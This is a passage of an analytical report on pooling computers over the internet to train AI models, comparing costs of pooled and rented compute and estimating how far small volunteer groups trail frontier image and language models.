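In tests by Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of seven benchmarks and LLaMA-2-70B on two, although LLaMA-2-70B was trained on almost twice as much text. This is good evidence that pooling does little harm to quality in models of this size. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, so the best pooled model was roughly level with an open model almost three years older.

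The batch sizes and timings in *Covenant-72B* imply that the run took about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or 81 days. If every peer had the minimum of eight chips, it used about 263,000 B200-hours, which would cost $2.1 million at the November 2026 list price of $7.99 an hour. On average, 24 peers submitted updates in each round, but the system used only 17 of those updates, so almost a third added nothing to the model. Some of the unused updates may have come from peers who were cheating rather than training.

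Lidin and colleagues say that peers spent 94.5% of their time computing and only 70 seconds per round communicating, with download speeds of at most 500 megabits a second. That speed looks too low. By the compression arithmetic above, each peer's update was about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits a second would take ten minutes, and a peer would spend about a third of its time waiting. Seventy seconds fits a connection about eight times faster, so the intended figure may have been 500 megabytes a second.

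### Pluralis's public runs

Pluralis held its first public run in 2025. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes it as a pipeline-parallel run at the 7.5-billion-parameter scale, based on SWARM. Pluralis trained the successor model, Pluralis-8B, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026.

Participants in the 2026 run needed only one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, but they also needed 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits a second, which rules out many homes. Avraham and colleagues describe the machines as mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections, and 55% were RTX 4090s or 5090s. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which is typical of a server and very unusual in a home computer, so many of the gaming cards were probably in data centres or professional workshops.

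Pluralis also supplied a large part of the computing. It ran 44 machines, including all those for the first and last parts of the model, while about 60 outside machines worked on the middle at any time. If all of Pluralis's machines had the same chips, they provided about 56% of the pool's rated speed. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, and 208 of those got in, mostly after waiting for hours. Pluralis limited how many could join, partly because extra copies of the same layers drift further apart.

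Avraham and colleagues say the outside operators "saw the importance and potential impact" of the project. Pluralis also gave each operator a contribution score. Long had earlier proposed rewarding contributors with part-ownership of the models they train. No participant would ever hold all the weights, so people would have to pay the network to use the model. This scheme would give contributors a reason to join, but a group that wanted to publish its weights could not use it.

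The pool processed 63% as much text per unit of rated speed as a central H100 cluster. Its 104 machines therefore did the work of about 25 H100s, or roughly three ordinary rented servers. Those servers could have done the run in about five weeks for $63,000, at $3 an hour per H100.

### Image models

Volunteers trained an image generator over the internet before Stable Diffusion existed. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2021, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues invited viewers to help train a model similar to OpenAI's original DALL-E on whatever hardware they had. *Training Transformers Together* (2022) describes the resulting pictures as reasonable for a number of prompts.

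A newer method for diffusion models needs no communication between the machines during training. McAllister, Tancik and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Diffusion Models*, derive it from what a denoiser learns. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the best prediction is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is. An average over a whole collection can be rebuilt from averages over its parts:

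**u(x) = Σₖ p(k | x) · uₖ(x)**

Here x is the noisy image, p(k | x) is the probability that it came from group k of the training images, and uₖ is the prediction of an expert, a separate model trained only on that group. Developers sort the images into groups by content and train a small network called a router to estimate the probabilities. McAllister and colleagues, at Berkeley and the company Luma AI, used this method to train a model with 24 billion parameters on eight separate GPU servers in less than a week.

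Bagel Labs, a start-up, used the same idea for Paris, which it released in October 2025. For *Paris*, Jiang, Seraj and colleagues (2025) split 11 million images into eight groups and trained an expert with 605 million parameters on each. Training the experts took 120 GPU-days on the A40, an older data-centre GPU. Paris could have used volunteers' machines, but Jiang and colleagues list only commercial clouds and local clusters.

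They tested ways of combining the experts on a smaller version, with 129 million parameters per expert:

| Method | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One ordinary model trained on all the images | 29.6 |
| The expert that the router considered most suitable | 30.6 |
| The two most suitable experts | 22.6 |
| All eight experts | 47.9 |

In theory, all eight experts together should do best. The poor result suggests that the experts made bad predictions for images unlike their training images, or that the router gave them too much weight. Using two experts works well but doubles the computing needed to generate a picture.

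The larger version of Paris scored an FID of 12.45 with one expert at a time. Jiang and colleagues estimate that McAllister and colleagues' model scored between 5.5 and 10.5 but used 16 times as many GPU-days. Paris is also worse value than MicroDiT, which reached a similar FID on a different set of images. By Jiang and colleagues' conversion, Paris took the equivalent of 72 days on an A100, or about 690 H100-hours. That would cost about $2,100 at $3 an hour, compared with $1,500 for MicroDiT. Paris also makes pictures only 256 pixels square.

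The method could still suit volunteers better than any other. Each expert took about 15 days to train on one A40 and should take no longer on an RTX 4090, a faster card with plenty of memory for the job. A volunteer would download one group of images, train an expert on them without interruption from other volunteers, and upload it. If a machine failed, only its expert would be affected. Somebody would still have to sort the images and train the router.

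### Can pooling catch up with the frontier?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest pooled runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and December 2025, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. The largest pooled runs had used roughly 1,000 times less compute than models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. At those rates, a 1,000-fold gap would close in five years, and five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold.

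Epoch AI does not expect the trends to continue. It thinks pooled training at frontier scale is technically feasible, because developers have not yet combined most of the methods for saving bandwidth, but it doubts that a pool could find enough machines. Frontier companies can build efficient data centres and have little reason to join a pool, so the chips would have to come from smaller firms and individuals. Even a pool with as much compute as a frontier company would produce a somewhat worse model, because of the losses from infrequent averaging and compression.

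The increase needed for parity supports this view. Growing 20-fold a year for five and a half years would multiply compute about 14 million times. Epoch AI judges that pooled runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they did in 2025. It says the current pace could last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B do not show growth at that rate either, since both runs were smaller than the largest pooled runs of 2025, which Epoch AI put at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The gap in computing speed may also be larger than Epoch AI estimated. It put the throughput of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre's. The batch sizes and timings in *Covenant-72B* imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make the data centre about 4,000 times faster.

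### The Folding@home ceiling

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. Public interest in the coronavirus brought its computing power to a peak in spring 2020. Epoch AI gives that peak as 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, while Long gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸, from more than two million devices, 1.4 million of which were ordinary processors rather than GPUs.

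At Epoch AI's figure, a network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. This is similar to the training compute of GPT-4 and other leading models of 2023 and 2024, but far below the frontier of 2025. The total is optimistic because it assumes that the peak lasts for all 100 days and that pooling wastes no compute. Epoch AI's pattern gives a sixfold penalty for 10,000 machines, which would reduce the useful total to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

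Folding@home's peak is only a rough guide to what volunteers could supply today, because home computers have improved. About 15,000 RTX 4090s, at their lower rated speed of 165 trillion FLOP per second, would match it. A project that attracted a small fraction of the world's gaming cards could exceed it, if the cards' owners had fast enough internet connections.

Volunteers could reach a fixed level of image quality with a tiny fraction of the machines they would need to compete at the frontier of language models. On paper, Folding@home's peak speed equals that of about 2,500 H100s. At that speed, a pool could do as much computing as i1's final run in about nine hours, and as much as Z-Image's whole workflow in just over five days.

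Payment could attract far more hardware. Long notes that Bitcoin mining used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while 350,000 H100s would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's equipment and infrastructure at $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a frontier model in 2025. Long argues that volunteers alone cannot match central clusters and that contributors need a financial reward. His company has an interest in this claim because it is building such a reward system, but the difference between Folding@home and Bitcoin supports him. The comparison is weak evidence of how much of that money would go to AI, because Bitcoin pays miners automatically, while a share in a model is worth something only if people will pay to use it.

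### Pooling and renting compared

For a group that has to pay for its chips, pooling computers over the internet usually makes training more expensive. Suppose eight sponsors each offer to pay for a server. Putting their money into one cluster would give them the work of all eight servers. If the servers are far apart, drift between the copies of the model reduces the useful work to that of about five, and waiting for the network reduces it further. A donated server makes sense when the donor has idle machines and would not give cash instead.

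Pooling rented gaming cards might save a little money, since they are cheap for their speed. The Pluralis-8B run used about 100,000 card-hours, which would cost $31,000 at the 2026 price of $0.31 an hour for an RTX 5090. That is about half the price of the three H100 servers that could have done the job. But many of the cards were faster, more expensive models, and the run also needed staff to monitor it and hundreds of separate processes to feed data to the pool. These extra costs would probably cancel out the saving for a small group.

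Pooling saves the most when volunteers already own suitable cards and pay only for electricity. The table compares one rented server of eight H100s with 60 pooled gaming cards, about the number of outside machines Pluralis admitted at once. It assumes that each gaming card does a quarter of an H100's work, the average in the Pluralis run, and draws 575 watts, the maximum for an RTX 5090. It also assumes that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

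| Run | H100-hours | Time on one server | Rent at $3 an hour | Time on 60 pooled cards | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroDiT | 500 | 2.6 days | $1,500 | 1.4 days | $170 |
| i1 | 21,000 | 109 days | $63,000 | 58 days | $7,200 |
| Z-Image | 314,000 | 4.5 years | $942,000 | 2.4 years | $108,000 |

For a model like MicroDiT, pooling would save about $1,300 but require software that took Pluralis and Prime Intellect years to develop. A small donation or one volunteer with a gaming card is a better option. Asuka-FM, for example, needed only one RTX 4090 for a week.

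i1 is a better candidate, because $63,000 is a large sum for a volunteer group. But its denoiser is too large for one gaming card, so the group would have to split it between machines, as Pluralis did, or replace it with several smaller experts. The quarter-of-an-H100 figure comes from a language model, and an image model that passes different amounts of data between its layers might do better or worse.

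Training a model like Z-Image in three months would take about 580 cards running day and night, almost ten times the 60 outside machines that Pluralis has managed at once.

Pooling can also help a group that has the money but cannot find enough chips in one place. During a shortage like the one in early 2026, the group could rent single servers from several companies and train one expert on each, as Bagel Labs did with its mixture of clouds. It would pay somewhat more for the same quality but would not have to wait for a large cluster.

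## How fast the frontier moves and how far small groups trail it

Leading AI companies train larger and more expensive models every year, so a small group can fall further behind even while its costs drop. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year and training cost about 3.5-fold. Developers of the leading image models publish much less. In September 2026, the best open-weight image model was about ten months behind the closed ones in human votes. A group that trains its own models is probably further behind. If its budget stays fixed and the language-model trend also holds for images, its lag will grow by about six months a year.

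### Compute and cost at the frontier

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, growing about 10,000-fold in total. The 90% confidence interval for yearly growth is fourfold to sixfold.

Researchers estimate how fast the frontier moves by plotting each model's training compute against its release date and fitting an exponential trend. In 2024 Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by compute when it came out. The estimated growth rate depends on the period, the kind of model, and whether the trend includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two go-playing programs from Google DeepMind that used enormous amounts of compute to simulate games.

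| Top-ten models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9–5.7 |
| All kinds, without the two AlphaGo programs | after 2018 | 4.2-fold | 3.6–4.9 |
| All kinds, with them | after 2018 | 3.3-fold | 2.8–4.1 |
| Language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1–7.3 |

Epoch AI also checked the trend against known models. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of fourfold a year would give 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and fivefold would give 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. The largest run in Epoch AI's data since then, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 24 times GPT-4's compute in a little over two years, or just under fourfold a year.

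Cost grows more slowly than compute because chips improve. In their 2024 paper, Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of 41 frontier models from the price of the hardware, counting only the value that the hardware lost during the run:

**hardware cost ≈ value of a chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32**

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the 0.32 comes from how quickly newer chips make old ones less valuable. A chip worth $30,000, including its share of the server, would cost about $1.10 per hour of training, before electricity.

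By this method, the cost of frontier training had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead gave 2.5-fold. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs raised the estimate to 3.0-fold. Google does not sell TPUs, so the team had to estimate what they cost to make.

Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for growth in training cost is 3.5-fold a year. This is close to the other trends, since compute growing fivefold a year on chips that give 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year implies cost growth of about 3.4-fold. The 2024 paper covered a longer and earlier period and models of every kind, which probably explains part of the difference between the two figures.

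The cost of the most expensive individual runs seems to have grown more slowly. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, or about twofold a year. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million and projected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. On their trend, the record would have reached about $740 million by July 2026, but a tenfold rise from their GPT-4 estimate gives $400 million. The true record may be higher because many recent models have no cost estimate. Frontier cost has therefore grown between twofold and 3.5-fold a year.

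### What is known about leading image models

Language models dominate all of these trends. Most of the companies behind the leading image generators, including OpenAI, Google, ByteDance (Seedream) and Black Forest Labs (FLUX.2), don't disclose their training compute. Alibaba published a total for Z-Image but not for its larger Qwen-Image models.

The few public compute totals suggest slower growth. Stable Diffusion 1.5 took the equivalent of about 60,000 H100-hours in 2022, and Z-Image took 314,000 in late 2025, an increase of about 1.7-fold a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, though, and Z-Image was not the best image model at the time.

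The leading image models now also build on large language models, which makes their cost hard to define. According to Duke University's blog post *A New Top Banana* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Image 2 uses the GPT-5 series to plan a picture's layout and check its spelling before drawing it. Google's Nano Banana Pro builds on the company's Gemini 3 Pro language model and had the same training, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

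The underlying language model can cost far more to train than an ordinary image model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. On H100s running at half their rated speed, that would take about 37 million GPU-hours and cost $111 million at $3 an hour, over 100 times as much as Z-Image's whole workflow. OpenAI trained GPT-5 mainly for other purposes, so the extra cost of adding image generation may be modest. But a small group copying the whole design would need a language model of similar ability. In practice it would use an existing open-weight model, as the i1 team did for its text encoder, which came from Google.

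Large companies also have far more hardware than any image model so far seems to have needed. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. In 13 minutes it could do as much computing as Z-Image's whole workflow used, and in under a minute as much as i1's final run used.

### The gap in human votes

On 5 October 2025, Tencent's open-weight HunyuanImage 3.0 took first place on the voting site Arena, ahead of Google's Nano Banana, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0* (2025). Closed models soon moved ahead again. The last column below uses the Elo formula to estimate how often voters would prefer the leader's picture.

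| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Leader preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | 1,264 | 1,152 | 112 | 66% |
| 3 June 2026 | 1,384 | 1,204 | 180 | 74% |
| Mid-November 2026 | 1,429 | 1,227 | 202 | 76% |

The ratings come from Arena. HunyuanImage 3.0 scored 1,152 in both December 2025 and November 2026, so the scale seems to have stayed fairly stable. The gap widened because the closed models improved faster than the open-weight ones.

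Arena rates the best open model in its art category, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, at "86% of the frontier score". This percentage has no useful meaning, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary and only differences between ratings count.

A lag in months is easier to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists human-preference scores and release dates, which show when a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. The scores are from late September 2026.

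| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First closed model to match it | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | August 2024 | 841 | Midjourney v6 (874) | December 2023 | 8 months |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 888 | FLUX.1 pro (890) | August 2024 | 12 months |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 2025 | 944 | GPT Image 1 (1,010) | April 2025 | 5 months |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 1,000 | GPT Image 1 (1,010) | April 2025 | 7 months |
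| Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | June 2026 | 1,011 | Seedream 4.0 (1,028) | September 2025 | 9 months |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | 1,035 | Nano Banana Pro (1,100) | November 2025 | 10 months |

These lags could be off by several months. Most scores have a margin of error of about nine points, and Ideogram 4.0 is statistically tied with GPT Image 1. If that tie counts as a match, Ideogram's lag is 14 months. The list also leaves out some older closed models, such as early versions of Midjourney. HunyuanImage 3.0 scored well below GPT Image 1 here, so its first place on Arena may have overstated its quality.

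The top model, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, scored 1,195, which is 160 points above Qwen-Image-2.1. Z-Image Turbo, a faster version of Z-Image, scored 941. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which a small group can now match on GenEval for under $100, scored 548. Voters would choose its picture over the top model's about 2% of the time.

Fully open models are harder to place because Artificial Analysis has no category for them and does not list i1. In automated tests, i1 beat FLUX.1 dev. If voters agreed, i1 would score above FLUX.1 dev's 841, and the leader would be at most 354 points ahead and win at most 88% of votes between the two. FLUX.1 dev came out 22 months before i1 and was about eight months behind Midjourney v6, which would put i1 up to two and a half years behind the closed frontier. This estimate is rough because i1's pictures look worse than its benchmark scores suggest.

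### Lags in language models

Epoch AI has measured the same kind of lag for language models, mostly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Comparison with the best closed models | Lag | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, overall index | 3 months | October 2025 |
| Open-weight models, overall index | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months | September 2026 |
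| Open-weight models, cyber security | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Models that run on one gaming card | 6–12 months | August 2025 |

The overall estimate of the lag may be too short. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 index points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The frontier advances by about 14 points a year, so it would take about seven months to gain 8 points. That estimate is closer to the single-skill results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

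The last row is about running a model, which takes far less computing than training it. Epoch AI found that an RTX 5090 graphics card, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

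Companies such as Alibaba, LG and Tencent paid to train most of these models, so the table shows how long people wait for weights they can download. A volunteer group with a gaming card can run a model seven months behind the frontier, but it could not have trained that model itself.

### Efficiency as a substitute for compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. Anthropic, for instance, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. An efficiency gain closes the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

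A poorer developer could catch up by inventing better methods faster than the leaders, which is one of three ways the analysis covers. Epoch AI expects the leaders to innovate faster, because testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and they have more of it and can pay more for researchers. But scarcity pushes developers to try risky ideas that save compute, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has produced several.

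A poorer developer could also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes using several times less compute. But copying takes time, and the leaders keep advancing while the copier trains its model. The leaders can also copy methods from poorer developers, especially those who publish everything.

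The most promising route is to train on the outputs of a stronger model, often called distillation. DeepSeek used its R1 model to teach smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with mixed results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest maths) | MATH (school contest maths) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
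| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Smaller distilled models keep a narrow skill fairly well, as the MATH scores show, but they do worse on the harder tests. Epoch AI's author would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Distillation still saves a lot of compute. Olmo 3, a fully open language model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was one part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving.

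Epoch AI concludes, with limited confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it, and that the other two routes help the leaders about as much as anyone else. The same reasoning applies to small groups that train image models, which already use a form of distillation when they train on pictures from GPT Image, FLUX and Midjourney. But their gap is much larger than tenfold. A group with $50,000 has about a twelfth of what Z-Image cost, and probably a far smaller fraction of what the leading closed models cost.

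### How long until a model is affordable

The formula for the lag between a firm and a volunteer group also works for a single model. If a run costs C dollars today, the group has B dollars and the cost of the same quality falls by a factor of f each year, the wait in years is:

**t = ln(C / B) / ln(f)**

Take Z-Image's 314,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, or $628,000, and a group with $50,000. The ratio of cost to budget is 12.6. If better methods and data cut the compute needed threefold a year and rents stay the same, the group waits ln(12.6) / ln(3), or about 2.3 years. Changes in the price of compute can shorten or lengthen the wait:

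| Price of compute | Yearly fall in cost | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3-fold | 2.3 years |
| 1.49 times cheaper each year, as in Epoch AI's price-performance trend | 4.5-fold | 1.7 years |
| Rents rise 26% a year | 2.4-fold | 2.9 years |

Listed H100 prices rose 32% in the year to December 2026, so the third case is not extreme. At $3 an hour, the run would initially cost $942,000, and the wait would be 2.7 years if rents stayed stable.

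The threefold efficiency gain is an assumption. It is set near the low end of the estimated twofold to eightfold yearly fall in the resources needed to match Stable Diffusion 2's quality, because much of that early saving came from one-off fixes.

*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a faster fall in the compute needed to match an earlier language model. The median is about 16-fold a year, and the averages are 44-fold to nearly 60-fold. But the analysis had to leave out closed models with unknown training compute. OpenAI's o1, for instance, reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 first and may have used less compute. Without o1, the starting point is Grok 3's much larger run, which makes the later fall look steeper.

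The table gives the wait for a $628,000 model at two budgets.

| Yearly fall in cost | Budget of $50,000 | Budget of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 5-fold | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 8-fold | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 16-fold | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |

i1 came close to Z-Image's benchmark scores with a fifteenth of the compute, seven months after Z-Image's release. With f = 3, the formula predicts that a reduction of that size takes about two and a half years. This is one rough comparison, and it favors i1, but f = 3 may still be too pessimistic for models of this kind.

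For a frontier language model the wait is much longer. At the $111 million estimated above for GPT-5's compute, a group with $50,000 would wait seven years if costs fell threefold a year, and almost three years if they fell 16-fold.

The formula also leaves out any delay before the group can use a new method. If leading developers keep a method secret and others take half a year to work it out, the group's wait grows by about half a year.

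### Chasing a moving frontier

The waiting time applies to one model, but the leaders will have released better ones by the time the group can afford it. Suppose the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of g each year. A model released s years from now then costs C × gˢ when it comes out, and its cost starts to fall. The group can afford it in year T, where:

**T = ln(C / B) / ln(f) + s × (1 + ln(g) / ln(f))**

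The first term is the wait for today's model. The second is the extra wait for a model released later, which is more than one year for each year between the releases because later models cost more to train. Each calendar year therefore advances the frontier the group can afford by only 1 / (1 + ln(g) / ln(f)) years. With g = 3.5 and f = 3, that is 0.47 years, or a little under six months.

To see how this adds up, suppose that today's frontier image model costs $628,000 and the group's budget stays at $50,000.

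| Years from now | Newest frontier model the group can match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | today's | 2.3 years |
| 5 | the one released 1.3 years from now | 3.7 years |
| 10 | the one released 3.6 years from now | 6.4 years |

The group's models improve every year in this example. By year ten it can train something much better than today's best model for the same $50,000, although it has fallen four years further behind the leaders.

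The result depends on both growth rates. The next table shows how many months of frontier progress a fixed budget gains per calendar year. Its columns cover four rates of growth in frontier cost: zero, the 1.7-fold growth from Stable Diffusion to Z-Image, the 2.4-fold growth in Cottier and colleagues' paper, and Epoch AI's latest figure of 3.5-fold.

| Yearly fall in cost | g = 1 | g = 1.7 | g = 2.4 | g = 3.5 |
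|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 3-fold | 12 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| 5-fold | 12 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 16-fold | 12 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

While frontier costs are rising, a group with a fixed budget advances by less than 12 months of frontier progress each year, however fast efficiency improves. Faster efficiency gains make the lag much smaller, but they cannot stop it from growing.

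### Slower frontiers and larger budgets

If the cost of leading image models stopped growing, g would be 1 and the lag in the example would stay at 2.3 years. The leaders would still improve through better methods, and the group would keep following them. The lag would shrink only if quality reached a limit.

Image realism may be close to such a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in December 2026 that US adults correctly identified AI-generated images 54% of the time for models released since 2025, compared with 71% for early Midjourney models. Guessing would give 50%. But people also judge whether a picture matches the prompt, arranges objects sensibly and spells words correctly. The best rating on Arena rose by 165 points between December 2025 and November 2026, so voters were still noticing improvements. A ceiling on realism alone probably will not let small groups catch up.

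Frontier spending could also slow for reasons outside image generation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the cost of the hardware behind the largest training run under three scenarios:

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | Disappointing progress, and investment levels off after clusters already under construction |
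| Median | $200 billion | The threefold yearly growth continues to 2030, then slows to 20% a year |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | Investors expect widespread automation, and growth then slows to 30% a year |

In the median scenario, power and chip supply limit growth after 2030. If training costs then also grew by 20% a year, a fixed budget would gain about ten months of frontier progress per calendar year at f = 3. The group's lag would almost stop growing but would not shrink. These projections date from May 2025, and two of the largest spenders show no sign of slowing yet. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

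A group can also raise more money. If its budget grows by a factor of b each year, its affordable frontier advances by (ln f + ln b) / (ln f + ln g) years per calendar year. Doubling the budget every year raises this rate from 5.6 months per calendar year to about nine. To keep the lag constant, the budget has to grow as fast as frontier costs, 3.5-fold a year. A $50,000 budget would then have to reach about $2.1 million after three years and $26 million after five. The $26 million is close to the yearly average of Ai2's award from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

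A single large donation that raised the budget tenfold, to $500,000, would let the group match every frontier model about 2.1 years sooner at f = 3. After that, the lag would grow at the same pace as before.

Pooled language-model runs grew faster than the frontier until late 2025, but image groups have no comparable record of growth. They may have the best chance of keeping up if leading image models need much less growth in compute than language models, closer to the table's 1.7-fold column. The 3.5-fold column is the better guide if the leaders keep building image generators on top of their newest language models.
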